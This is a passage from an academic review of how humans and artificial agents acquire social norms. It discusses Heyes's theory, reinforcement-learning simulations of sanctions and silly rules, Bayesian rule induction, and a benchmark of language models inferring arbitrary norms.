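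That is a reasonable choice for simulating how adults come to disapprove of smoking, but it means the theory can't show whether learners need inborn norm mechanisms. The people who wrote the training text may have had such mechanisms, and the network would then have learned from what those mechanisms produced. Even if a society of pattern completers kept its norms perfectly, nativists could accept the result without changing their minds.

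Heyes does explain how the process began. According to *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations*, she thinks small changes to ape-like minds were enough. The first learners could comply with norms and enforce them without a norm gadget, using general learning and a stronger interest in one another. Ways of thinking about norms then varied, and groups whose ways served them well passed them on to more people. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature* reports that she favours cultural group selection, in which a practice spreads because groups that have it do better than groups that lack it. Literacy, her main example of a gadget, did not spread this way, so the comparison with reading gives this part of her theory little support.

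Selection can explain why a useful way of thinking spreads, but not how anyone first came to think that way. In *Normative expectations in Human and Non-Human Animals*, Monsó and Moore raise this problem about language. "I do not like your behaviour" reports a feeling, while "Your behaviour is inappropriate" appeals to a standard beyond the speaker. Nativists can say that people began to talk in the second way because they had evolved a norm psychology. Heyes needs to explain how such talk arose among people who did not yet have normative concepts. She admits she has no detailed account of how language produces normative thinking in children. She adds that normative thinking could be a gadget even if language is an instinct. But an instinct for language would not by itself explain where the idea of "ought" came from.

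Toolmaking may fill part of this gap. Birch, in *The skilful origins of human normative cognition*, proposes that people first evolved the ability to represent standards of correct performance in order to learn and teach crafts, and later applied it to social norms. Pain (2023), in *Gadgets meet artefacts*, uses stone tools to estimate when this happened. The earliest tools plausibly required no rich normative thinking. But from about 600,000 years ago, toolmakers often shaped and thinned stone with tools of antler, bone or wood, and Pain thinks they probably needed explicit instruction. Standards for making a good tool could have led to rules for teaching, and eventually to ideas such as fairness, without teachers at any earlier stage needing the full capacity for normative thinking.

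This route makes the regress much less of a problem, but it does not clearly favour Heyes. Birch himself believes that people inherit the relevant skill genetically. Over several hundred thousand years, natural selection could also have favoured children who needed less teaching, until something that people once had to learn became inborn. Heyes replies by citing research on fear, which found that snakes catch people's attention more readily than flowers do, but that a learned fear of snakes fades no more slowly than other learned fears. She concludes that evolution changed what people notice but not the learning process. The same may be true of norms, but evidence about snakes can't establish it.

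### Wanting to comply and predicting what one will do

Heyes finds internalisation too vague to be a helpful concept, but her theory can accommodate it. The learners she describes respond to rewards and penalties, so guilt can make a violation unpleasant even when nobody else will react. It is less obvious what internalisation could mean for a pattern completer, which only predicts what someone like itself would do.

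The theory can at least separate knowing a norm from following it. A network that predicts what an honest person would do can also predict what a con artist would do. Both characters know the same norms but behave differently because their answers to "What kind of person am I?" differ. Researchers can also run a removal test by adding the information that nobody will ever find out.

Suppose the simulated person passes this test. Alice finds a wallet on an empty road and returns it because that is the most likely continuation of her story. That would be so whether she could not bear to keep the wallet or never thought of keeping it. Offering her more money might distinguish these cases, since someone with an inner penalty for keeping it should give in once the gain exceeds that penalty. But a pattern completer would also give in, at about the point where it had learned that people like Alice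 do. It could reproduce the behaviour of someone who wants to be honest without having anything that corresponds to that desire.

Pattern completion fits people whose compliance depends on what others do and think, like most of those Gächter and colleagues questioned. It is harder to apply to the minority who would wait at the red light regardless. Leibo and colleagues could reply that these people firmly see themselves as rule-followers, and that this self-image outweighs what they see around them. But to explain why the self-image withstands temptation, they would need to say why some predictions people make about themselves are so much harder to revise than others.

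## What reinforcement-learning agents needed before norms emerged

Agents that learn only by reinforcement offer a cleaner test than language models because they have no human text to copy norms from. Their neural networks start with random settings and a programmer decides what rewards them, so any other disposition they start with must come from the design. The best-known simulations of these agents appeared between 2018 and 2024. Studies from 2026 have confirmed some of their findings and revised others.

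### A taboo on poisonous berries

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, built a small two-dimensional world in which eight agents at a time look for berries of 24 colours. Each berry earns 4 points, and there are plenty for everyone. Pink berries are poisonous, but the poison takes 100 time steps to work, after which every berry the agent eats earns only 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries and met other agents, so it can hardly tell what caused the loss, a difficulty researchers call a credit assignment problem. Discounting makes this worse because the agents value a reward 1% less for each step of delay, so a loss 100 steps away keeps only about 37% of its weight.

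An agent can also fire a punishing beam at a neighbour, and the effect on the punisher's score depends on whether the neighbour is marked. Köster and colleagues compared three conditions that differed in which agents get marked. With no rules, no agent is marked. Under the "important rule", an agent that eats a pink berry is marked by a change of colour that the other agents can see but it cannot. Under the "silly rule", eating either a pink berry or one particular harmless berry marks the agent. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had introduced the term "silly rules" in 2019 for norms that people enforce even though breaking them does no direct harm, such as many rules about dress.

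| | Punisher | Target | Group as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting an unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Hitting a marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

With these payoffs, firing at others indiscriminately gains points on average only if more than four in seven of the agents hit are marked, so punishers have to learn to recognise the mark. A violator gains 4 points from eating the berry but risks losing 35, so eating it stops being worthwhile once the chance of punishment exceeds about 11%. Because there are so many other berries, a much smaller chance should be enough to deter violators. The payoffs give agents good reason to track sanctions but none to care about the rule itself.

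The agents learned to avoid the poison under either set of rules, but never without rules. After the initial learning, groups with rules also collected more reward than groups without them, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment. Agents with rules learned the necessary skills in order. They first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and ate fewer forbidden berries only once punishment had become reliable.

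The environment supplied much of this normative order. It determined which berries were forbidden, detected every violation, displayed it to onlookers and rewarded them for punishing it. Köster and colleagues compare the arrangement to medieval Iceland, where a law speaker declared acts unlawful and private citizens enforced the law. They acknowledge that they supplied a "hefty reward" for punishing and did not show that punishment would evolve. Without that reward, punishers would have lost 20 points with every hit, as they did in the condition without rules, where agents gave up punishing fastest. The agents learned how to enforce a rule and how to avoid punishment, but neither the rule nor the motive to enforce it emerged in this experiment.

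The designers also made agents lose points when the beam hit them. Köster and colleagues suggest that the beam could stand for a raised eyebrow that makes someone feel ashamed. On that reading, the designers gave the agents an aversion to disapproval as well. If the beam is more like a blow, the agents needed only the ordinary tendency to avoid losing points.

### Why a pointless rule helped

Forbidding the harmless berry as well made agents spend time and points punishing one another for eating something harmless, but it also gave them more violators to practise on early in training. This practice helped them enforce both rules, because an agent always has to notice the mark, approach, aim and fire, whereas it must learn to comply with each rule separately by recognising the particular berry to avoid. Once the agents had become good at punishing, any agent that ate a pink berry was quickly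 and almost certainly punished, which made it much easier to learn to avoid pink berries.

Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations under each set of rules and divided training into ten equal periods. The populations with the silly rule temporarily earned more, with significant differences in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods (p = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022). The first two differences remained significant after correction for ten comparisons. Later in training, these populations also ate fewer forbidden berries in total, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden.

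Populations that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth. The correlation was strong under the important rule (−0.79) but weaker and not statistically significant under the silly rule (−0.39), where all the populations punished heavily. To check what individual agents had learned, the experimenters put them one at a time in an empty room with a single berry or a single marked agent. Agents trained with the silly rule avoided the poisonous berry more and punished the marked agent sooner. Nobody was there to punish them for eating the berry, but the experimenters had switched off learning, so the agents could not learn that eating it would now go unpunished.

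*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, tested when the extra taboo, or silly rule, helps most. Its benefit tended to be larger in bigger groups, with more kinds of berry and with slower poison, although none of these trends was steady. Some populations with only the important rule also relapsed into punishing innocent agents, which did not happen in populations with the silly rule. Practice may therefore help to keep enforcement accurate as well as to establish it. These results do not show that human societies have silly rules for this reason. A fuller explanation would also have to account for why individuals who refuse to help enforce silly rules do not do better than everyone else.

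### Agents that learn what their group punishes

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, by Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues, removed the official list of forbidden acts, so the agents had to work out what counted as wrong from how their own group behaved. Vinitsky and colleagues call this design the Classifier Norm Model.

Whenever one agent has another within range of its beam, it has an opportunity to sanction. Firing counts as disapproval, and holding fire counts as approval. All agents learn about all of these events, as if through gossip or a shared database. Each agent uses them to train a classifier, a separate neural network that looks at a scene and estimates how likely someone in the group is to disapprove. If Ψ is this estimate and z is 1 when the agent in question fired and 0 when it did not, training reduces the following loss, averaged over all M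 opportunities:

loss = −(1/M) × Σ [z log Ψ + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ)]

If the classifier puts the chance of disapproval at 90%, the loss is about 0.1 when the agent fires and 2.3 when it does not, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

Agents refrain from firing much more often than they fire, so a classifier trained on raw frequencies might always predict approval. The training procedure avoids this by giving firing and not firing equal total weight. Suppose that agents encounter idlers and workers equally often, and fire at 6% of the idlers and 2% of the workers. With equal weighting, the classifier's output, Ψ, is about 0.6 for idlers and 0.3 for workers. Anything that the group punishes even slightly more often than average therefore ends up above 0.5, and the agent treats it as disapproved.

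The verdict then affects a pseudoreward, a form of intrinsic reward that the agent receives for its own use of the beam:

- firing when Ψ is at least 0.5 earns α;
- firing when Ψ is below 0.5 costs β;
- not firing earns nothing.

In the main experiments β was twice α, so firing brings a net reward only if more than two-thirds of an agent's shots agree with its classifier. The formula doesn't penalize an agent for behavior its own classifier labels as disapproved, so its only reason to comply is that other agents may fire at it. One hit freezes it for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards deducts 10 points and removes it from the game for another 25 steps. Vinitsky and colleagues built in a motive to enforce norms, but the agents may comply only because they track sanctions or out of habit.

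They tested the design in two games. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents eat red, green and blue berries, and each colour grows faster the more common it is. Agents can replant bushes in another colour, but this takes time away from eating. In the other game, a version of Clean Up, apples grow only if agents concentrate on clearing one of two kinds of pollution. Both games require the group to agree on a goal and to stop its members from leaving the work to others. Agents take on the colour of whatever they last planted or cleaned, and those that have only been eating turn grey. As in the earlier berry world, the designers made conduct easy to see, but this time they did not label any of it as wrong.

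Vinitsky and colleagues compared these groups with groups of plain learners, which used the same learning algorithm without a classifier's influence. The groups with the Classifier Norm Model concentrated more on a single colour or kind of pollution and earned more, even after losses from being punished. They fired the beam about as often as the plain learners in Allelopathic Harvest and more often in Clean Up, so the improvement must have come from how they used it.

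The first sanctions did not require a norm, because early in training agents fire partly at random and also have selfish reasons to fire, such as driving a rival away from a berry. If these shots happen to hit some kinds of agent more than others, the classifiers learn the pattern, the pseudoreward encourages every agent to punish the same targets, and the pattern grows stronger. The content of the norm therefore emerged during training, which is a stronger result than that of Köster and colleagues. But the agents began with a mechanism for classifying behaviour as approved or disapproved, and with a motive to punish accordingly. Muralidharan and colleagues make a similar point about societies of language models, arguing that designers who explicitly specify the components of a norm can demonstrate norm-following but learn less about how norms emerge.

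### How a group settles on a norm that nobody prefers

In Allelopathic Harvest, half the agents earn 2 points from a red berry, and the other half earn 2 from a green berry. Each agent earns 1 point from a berry of any other color. No agent earns the most from blue berries, yet some groups ended up planting mostly blue.

This can still be better than having no norm because of how berries grow. At each step, an empty site's chance of growing a berry is 0.0000025 times the number of sites of its colour. If all 384 sites were blue and empty, they would produce about 0.37 berries per step, worth 0.37 points. An even mixture of colours would produce only 0.12 berries per step, worth 0.20 points even if every red and green berry went to an agent that liked it best.

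Changing from blue to red would be better still, because it would double the points that red-lovers get from each berry, and green-lovers, who value red and blue equally, would lose nothing. But no agent can make this change alone. A single red site among 383 blue ones would grow berries at less than a three-hundredth of the rate of its neighbours. The agent that planted it would lose eating time, get almost nothing in return and turn visibly red in a group that punishes every colour but blue. Some of the agents punishing it would have gained from the change, but their classifiers record only whom the group punishes, not whether the norm benefits anyone.

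The colour a group settles on depends largely on what its agents happen to plant and punish early in training. Groups that had settled on a colour changed little after that, although a few of those that had settled on blue drifted slightly. Vinitsky and colleagues consider this arbitrariness realistic, since people also maintain inefficient and unfair norms. Successful enforcement is therefore not evidence that a norm benefits the people who enforce it.

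### Which parts of the design mattered

Vinitsky and colleagues changed one part of the design at a time in Clean Up, with ten runs for each change. In the main experiments, the classifier stopped learning after 50 million steps in Clean Up and 100 million in Allelopathic Harvest. The most revealing change was to let it keep learning throughout. The group's earnings then rose sharply before falling.

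They suggest two possible reasons. Once a norm is working, violations become rare, so the classifier sees few examples of what the group punishes and may forget them. Alternatively, agents may still fire at cooperators by accident after most free-riding has ended, and the classifier may learn from these shots to label cooperation as wrong. Either way, the norm lasted because the designers froze the classifier at a favourable moment, which they chose by watching a trial run until it reached 90% accuracy. A human community has nobody to do this for it, so its members would need another way to remember rules that people seldom break.

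The other two changes reduced earnings less. Agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw for themselves earned less than agents that knew of every sanction, but more than plain learners. Setting both the reward and the penalty for punishing at 0.9, just below the value of an apple, reduced earnings slightly. The design therefore does not depend on agents knowing of every sanction or on an overwhelming incentive to punish. But plain learners lacked both the classifier's output and the reward for acting on it, so the comparison with them does not show which mattered more.

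### Building in concern for others

Designers can also produce cooperation by giving agents preferences about how everyone fares. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) gave agents a dislike of unequal rewards. If N agents earn rewards r, agent i experiences:

rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

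The sums run over all the other agents. The first penalty is a simple version of envy, since it grows as others get ahead, and the second is a simple version of guilt about being ahead. In practice, the formula uses a running total of recent rewards. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose one of five agents has recently earned 10 and the others 2 each. Each of the four loses 5 × 8/4 = 10 to the envy penalty, while the richest loses 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 to the guilt penalty.

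The two feelings helped in different games. In the original Clean Up, where some agents have to do unrewarded work for the common good, guilt led agents to contribute, provided enough of them felt it. In Harvest, where apples stop growing back if agents pick an area bare, envy worked much better than guilt, even when only one agent in five had it. The envious agent fined those that took more than it did, which made overharvesting less attractive. Agents with neither feeling failed in both games. Like the taboo on pink berries, both feelings immediately penalise behaviour whose harm appears only later.

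The envious agents punished in response to unequal rewards, so they needed no norm to do it. They would have fined a neighbour just as readily if it had only been lucky. Hughes and colleagues built the aim of a fairness norm into their agents, so the agents did not have to learn from one another what the group considered fair.

Their agents could also see one another's rewards, which people cannot do. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) shows that this is unnecessary. Its agents learn to predict their own rewards, then use the same model to estimate what they would have earned in another agent's place. The best of these agents earned more than plain learners in all three games tested. In Clean Up, the inequity-averse ones produced more than agents that saw the true rewards, and left the worst-off agent with more than twice as much. The method still depends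 on seeing what others observe and do during training, and in the main experiments all the agents were rewarded for the same things. As in the earlier work, the agents' concern for others is built in.

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2019), Jane Wang and colleagues tried to evolve concern for others instead of writing it into the agents. A form of natural selection shaped how each agent responded to others' rewards, while the agents learned their behaviour within a lifetime. Concern for others evolved when cooperative agents mostly played with one another, or when a group shared the same intrinsic motivation and selection favoured motivations that did well for the group. It did not evolve when agents met at random and selection acted on each of them separately. The designers therefore still had to arrange the conditions that favoured it, much as Gintis's model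 needed internalisers to find one another. Vinitsky and colleagues add that these agents, too, had to see one another's rewards.

Few designers have built a motive to comply with norms into their agents. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) is an exception. It simulates a pandemic in which a norm supplied at the start prohibits infected agents from visiting public places. In some of the simulated societies, agents gain 0.5 for complying with the norm and lose 0.5 for violating it, to model pleasure and guilt. Other agents may also show disapproval or force them into quarantine.

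| Society | Infected agents who stay at home | Agents still healthy |
|---|---|---|
| No social reactions | 61% | 46% |
| Forced quarantine only | 96% | 78% |
| Less quarantine, plus guilt and shows of emotion | 95% | 67% |
| The same, with hints that warn of future sanctions | 99% | 98% |

Guilt and shows of emotion largely made up for less frequent quarantine in keeping infected agents at home, but they did no better than frequent quarantine. The best results came when agents also treated a cold look as a warning of possible punishment, which made them better at tracking sanctions. In this last society, 94% of agents also got vaccinated, which Tzeng and colleagues count as a norm that emerged without instruction. But the agents got vaccinated because it benefited them, and the norm they enforced did not cover vaccination, so vaccination was a common practice without the sanctions that would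 make it a norm.

### How far plain learners get

Agents have to pay attention to others before they can learn a norm from them. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Kamal Ndousse and colleagues found that plain reinforcement learners mostly failed to learn from an expert in their environment, even when following it would have helped. The agents learned to do so after the researchers adjusted the training environment and added an auxiliary task, predicting what the agent would see next. They could then also take cues from experts in unfamiliar settings. The prediction task made the agents account for others' behaviour, but it gave them no interest in approval and no concept of a rule.

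Köster's and Vinitsky's agents had a similar aid. Besides earning rewards, their networks had to learn how moments close together in time were related. Some of what these agents achieved may depend on this extra training, which is easy to overlook because it is neither a motive nor a belief about norms.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what sanctions alone can teach. It places a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or other public place where everyone else, apart from occasional violators, follows a hidden and arbitrary norm. The newcomer has to finish an errand without breaking the norm, and loses points for each violation. For each of 50 norms, the researchers trained plain reward learners from scratch, using two types of network.

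These learners succeeded in 8% and 13% of trials in the layouts where they had trained, and in 2% of trials in new ones. Almost all their successes involved norms about where one may go. They never succeeded with norms about queueing or about how and when to move. One of the two networks completed all the errands when there were no penalties for violations or collisions, so the errands themselves were not the obstacle. The learners sometimes learned to avoid a place but hardly ever applied the lesson elsewhere, much as one would expect of agents that don't anticipate rules. However, Li and colleagues trained them for only a million steps, whereas Köster and colleagues trained theirs for about a billion. More experience might have helped, at least in familiar layouts.

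Even agents with a great deal of cultural preparation may not propose enforcing norms themselves. *Internal vs. External* (2026) reports 30 trials in which artificial agents deliberated about rules for their own societies. They proposed many penalties, but always for an overseer or the simulation to impose. They never proposed that an agent should accept a loss to punish another, although a separate evolutionary search did produce such a rule. The motive to accept that loss therefore remains one of the hardest things to obtain without building it in. According to *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026), earlier designs often just gave agents a punishing action, relied on a reputation system or assumed that punishing would benefit the punisher.

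Some norms do not need this motive. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) analyses norms that coordinate behaviour through a signal, such as a traffic light. Suppose two drivers approach a crossing. If both stop, each gets 3. If only one goes, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both go, they crash and each gets 0. When one light is green and the other red, each driver does best by obeying as long as the other does. The driver who sees green gets 4 by going instead of 3 by stopping, and the driver who sees red gets 1 by stopping instead of 0 by going. Drivers who learn only from reward could therefore keep this norm going without punishing anybody.

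Drivers are tempted to run red lights if both lights are sometimes red. Stopping together is best for the pair, but a driver who sees red knows the other may have stopped too. If both lights are red a third of the time, and never both green, then half the time a driver sees red, the other driver does too. Stopping is then worth an average of (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and going is worth (4 + 0)/2 = 2. If both lights are red any more often than that, going is worth more than stopping, and the norm needs sanctions or some inner motive to survive.

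The simulations in which agents punished one another mostly dealt with this harder kind of norm, which requires agents to give something up. In each, the designers either made punishing benefit the punisher, gave agents a motive that led them to punish, or programmed them to punish. The designers were usually trying to produce cooperation, not to find the minimum it requires, so these results don't prove that a learner could never acquire the motive from feedback. The table places each system on the ladder of dispositions.

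| System | What the designers supplied | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, plain learners | Penalties for breaking a fixed norm | Learning from reward |
| Ndousse and colleagues | An extra prediction task and a suitable training environment | Learning from reward, with help in attending to others |
| Köster and colleagues | The rule, a visible mark on violators and payment for punishing them | Learning from reward; also wanting to enforce, if the payment stands for an inner motive |
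| Vinitsky and colleagues | A classifier for approved and disapproved behaviour, and a reward for punishing in line with it | Expecting that rules exist, and wanting to enforce them |
| Tzeng and colleagues | A prohibition, guilt about breaking it and sensitivity to hints | Caring about approval, and wanting to comply |
| Hughes and colleagues | Envy and guilt about unequal rewards, and sight of others' rewards | Closest to favouring a particular norm, though without any idea of a rule |
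| Mohamed and colleagues | Concern for how others fare, estimated from the agent's own rewards | As for Hughes and colleagues when the concern is about inequality; otherwise general benevolence, which has no step of its own |
| Wang and colleagues | Selection that favoured cooperative groups, and sight of others' rewards | Learning from reward at first; concern for others evolved later |

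## Whether learners can infer the rule behind a sanction

In several of these simulations, the designers made violations easy to recognise. Violators in Köster's simulation changed colour, and agents with the Classifier Norm Model could learn from every sanction in their group. People seldom get that much help. A newcomer who sees a frown can tell that she has done something wrong, but she has to work out what it was.

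### What a frown can teach

Suppose Ruth eats a tuna sandwich at her desk in a new office, and a colleague frowns. If she treats the frown only as a penalty, she will be less inclined to eat tuna at her desk, and perhaps to do similar things, such as eating an apple there. If she treats it as evidence of a rule, she will wonder which rule she broke. Suppose she considers two rules equally likely: no eating at desks, and no strong-smelling food indoors.

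The next day someone else eats an apple at a desk and nobody reacts. If people in this office react to four violations in five, the chance of silence is 20% under a ban on eating at desks and 100% under a ban on smelly food. Ruth's probability for the ban on eating at desks therefore falls from 50% to 0.2/(0.2 + 1), or 17%. If nobody reacts to a second apple, it falls to 4%.

Ruth will now eat apples at her desk, but she won't open a tin of sardines in the meeting room, even though nobody has ever frowned at her there. A learner that registers only its own penalties may avoid the apples and open the sardines. It learns nothing from the apples, because nothing happened to it, and the meeting room does not resemble the place where it was penalized.

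The severity of a sanction also matters less to Ruth. A frown does her almost no harm, but it can be as good evidence as a shout.

### Punishing to get a message across

Ruth's way of learning works best if people intend their reactions as messages. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested whether they do. Suppose an owner wants her dog to walk along a garden path and into the house, and gives it a biscuit for every step in the right direction. The dog will end up indoors if it takes the biscuits as a sign of what she wants, but if it wants as many biscuits as possible, it will keep stepping back and forward again and never go in. Ho and colleagues call this loop a positive reward cycle, and somebody who thought of biscuits purely as incentives would avoid creating one.

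In the first experiment, 39 people watched virtual dogs make single moves on a grid of nine squares and responded to each move with anything from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). Thirty-six of them created at least one loop that a treat-seeking dog could exploit. On average, a dog that walked up the path and came back through the flower beds would have gained 1.2 points per circuit. The kind of response made little difference. In a further group of 80, such loops were created by 36 of the 40 people who used physical responses, such as shocks and biscuits, and 35 of the 40 who used only praise and scolding.

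People might stop doing this once they saw a dog take advantage of it. Ho and colleagues therefore had 180 people train dogs that learned as they went along. Some of the dogs maximised reward. Others used the responses to work out which behaviour the trainer had in mind:

P(target behaviour | responses so far) ∝ P(responses so far | target behaviour) × P(target behaviour)

The last term, the prior, is how likely the learner considers each behaviour before getting any feedback. People taught both kinds of dog to stay on the path, but only the dogs that interpreted the responses went into the house reliably. The others walked back and forth on the path collecting praise, and the trainers did not reduce the praise to stop them. Two further experiments, one with children in place of the dogs, gave the same overall result.

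In simulations, a trainer that rewarded only arrival at the house and punished steps backwards or into the garden taught the task to every type of learner, including the reward maximisers. The reward maximisers had difficulty because real people did not train them this way. A learner that treats human feedback purely as reward can therefore go wrong even when it maximises that reward perfectly.

Sixteen participants in the first experiment mostly rewarded any step onto the path, in either direction, and punished any step into the garden, without signaling which step was best. Such feedback is close to how people communicate a norm, since it separates what is allowed from what is forbidden and leaves the learner to choose among the allowed steps.

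These participants knew their job was to teach, whereas someone who shouts at a queue-jumper may just be angry. But people seem to think of punishment as communication even when they are not training anyone. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveys a message. According to *Punishment*, a shorter account of this research, they sometimes prefer the harmless kind. If their expectation is correct, a group can uphold many of its norms with frowns alone, provided its members know how to interpret them.

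### Rules that children infer from one action

Children sometimes infer a rule when nobody has sanctioned anyone. In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2011), 64 three-year-olds watched an adult do something odd with unfamiliar objects. In one task, he used a suction cup to push a block across a board until it fell into a gutter. The child then had a turn, and afterwards a puppet got the block into the gutter by tilting the board.

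The adult never told the children how to do it. With half of them, he handled the objects as if he knew what they were for, and with the other half he looked puzzled and seemed to make the action up. The experimenters also varied whether he addressed the child by name and made eye contact, or worked alone at another table.

Children protested at Max's behaviour in an average of 2.47 of the four tasks when the adult seemed to know what he was doing, and in 1.13 when he seemed to be improvising. Whether he addressed them made no difference, so they did not need him to tell them that this was worth learning. Among children who had copied him exactly, the protest rate was still higher when he had seemed knowledgeable (70%) than when he had not (42%), so they weren't just defending what they had done themselves.

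About half the children who saw the adult improvise still protested at least once. Max had made some obvious mistakes earlier in the session, such as trying to draw with the wrong end of a pencil, which may have made the children more critical of him. But *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016), the source of the single-act finding in the section on inborn preparation, calls three-year-olds "promiscuous normativists". In that experiment, as Schmidt and Rakoczy describe it in *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms* (2023), an adult took some junk out of a rubbish bag and used a piece of wood to push a broken snail shell forward a little. The children took this to be the right way to handle the junk unless the adult had made the movement look like an accident.

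No group has a norm about pushing broken snail shells, so the children were wrong. But a learner who expects most deliberate actions to follow rules can pick up real rules quickly, and Schmidt and Rakoczy suggest that this tendency may be an important part of how children acquire so many of their culture's practices. Ruth needed a frown and two apples to be reasonably sure of her rule, whereas these children needed one demonstration. The experiments don't show where the expectation comes from.

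### Agents that expect shared rules

Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan gave artificial agents this expectation explicitly in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. Their agents live in a small world where they eat apples, keep a river clean and own land. A newcomer starts with a list of 68 possible rules, such as "don't take apples from other people's land", and gives each a 5% chance of being in force. It then watches three experienced agents for 300 steps. For each rule, it compares how likely their actions would be with and without it:

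new odds = old odds × (chance of the action if the rule holds ÷ chance of the action if it does not)

Suppose a newcomer sees that an agent does not take an apple from a neighbour's land. The newcomer estimates, using invented percentages for illustration, that agents would do this 90% of the time if the rule held and 40% of the time if it did not. Each such observation multiplies the odds that the rule holds by 2.25. The odds start at 1 to 19, so eight observations raise the probability from 5% to 97%, above the 95% at which the newcomer begins to comply. A single theft, with a probability of 10% if the rule held and 60% if it did not, would divide the odds by six. The newcomer estimates these probabilities by working out what a self-interested agent would do, so it learns most when someone passes up something they would have wanted.

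The newcomer assumes that everyone follows the same rules, so it can pool its observations of different agents, and eight in total are enough. If it thought that each of its three neighbours might have a private rule, it would need eight observations of each, or 24 in all, and it still wouldn't know whether any of these rules applied to newcomers. It also assumes that the others already know the rules for certain, so it doesn't have to estimate what each of them believes.

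Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan do not report how newcomers fare without these assumptions, so their results don't show how much the assumptions contribute. They point out that learners relying on trial and error need millions of steps to learn norms from sanctions. But their own agents also start with a fairly accurate model of the world and a list of rules that includes the right ones, and either could account for much of the difference in speed.

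When the experienced agents followed five rules, the newcomer found 83% of them on average, but only 32% of the rules it came to believe in were real. When there was one real rule, the newcomer found it 57% of the time, and only 6% of the rules it believed in were real. Some of the false rules overlapped with true ones. For example, anyone who has to clean the river when it is 30% polluted also has to clean it when it is 40% polluted. Others were coincidences. The newcomer concluded that nobody may move while more than 55% of the river is dirty, but the experienced agents cleaned the river so regularly that it never got that dirty.

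The newcomer also missed a real rule, that farmers must pay the agents who clean the river. Farmers had to chase after the cleaners to pay them and often failed, and after 300 steps the newcomer gave this rule only a 40% chance of being in force. Agents in this world never sanction each other. If they had scolded farmers who failed to pay, the newcomer could have inferred that the duty existed but was hard to fulfil.

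Agents that expect shared rules can create them where none existed. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three newcomers together with no experienced agents to learn from. Each tried following some possible rules for a while, and the others took this as evidence that the rules were in force. The group usually came to agree on several rules, many of them pointless. In some runs, the agents came to believe that they must not move while facing east. Norms can emerge this way without punishment, but only among agents that already want to follow whatever rules they find.

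### Language models in an unfamiliar community

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer only had to choose a rule from a list. Li and colleagues tested whether language models could find a rule without such a list, using NormGym, the set of simulated public places where plain reward learners did badly. They made the norms arbitrary so that the models could not already know them from their training text. One community might require people to queue in a zigzag, and another might require them to alternate between moving and waiting.

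The model spends 200 steps among other agents, at least one of which breaks the norm. When any agent breaks the norm, a red cross marks that agent for one step. The model writes down a hypothesis about the norm and revises it. It must then rely on its final hypothesis while running new errands, in which the shortest route always breaks the norm. A run counts as a success only if the model finishes the errand without breaking the norm.

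| | Success in the familiar layout | Success in a new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Reward learners trained from scratch (two types) | 8.0% and 12.7% | 2.0% for both |
| Best human runs | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol when told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |

Four smaller models succeeded at most 4% of the time. The developers of the three leading models have since released newer ones, which may do better. The human figures come from 50 people who each played under two norms, but count only the best performance for each of 25 norms. They therefore show that the puzzles are solvable, but a typical person would probably score lower.

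GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about twice as often once it knew the norm, so most of its failures came from not having worked out the norm. The models applied what they had learned fairly well in new places. Opus 5, for example, lost only four percentage points in an unfamiliar layout. It did best with norms about where one may go, at 69%, and worst with norms about sharing out seats and other resources, at 30%, which people also found hardest.

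The models' statements of the norm improved most after they had broken it themselves, far less after they saw another agent break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol decided that it must not go within six squares of anyone from another social group. It then watched other agents make 173 such moves without receiving a red cross, and gave up the idea only when it received a cross itself. Every violation in NormGym brings a cross, so a single unpunished move was enough to refute this belief. By comparison, Ruth needed only two apples, even though her colleagues missed one violation in five.

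The way Li and colleagues set up the models' memory may be part of the problem. Each model's memory held the last ten steps and a permanent list of violations, but no permanent list of unpunished moves. Still, ten steps contain many moves by other agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol's mistaken belief lasted for 56 steps. By contrast, most human players said they had relied on watching others, either alone or together with their own mistakes.

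Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Before training, it never succeeded. The best method, which taught it both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' actions were permitted, raised its success rate to 13.7%. The share of errands it completed also rose, from 23.5% to 44.1%, so some of the gain in success rate may reflect better navigation. The model still hardly changed its judgments in response to what others did. But training consisted of only 200 updates, so a larger model or more training might achieve more.

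### Whether learners need a built-in idea of norms

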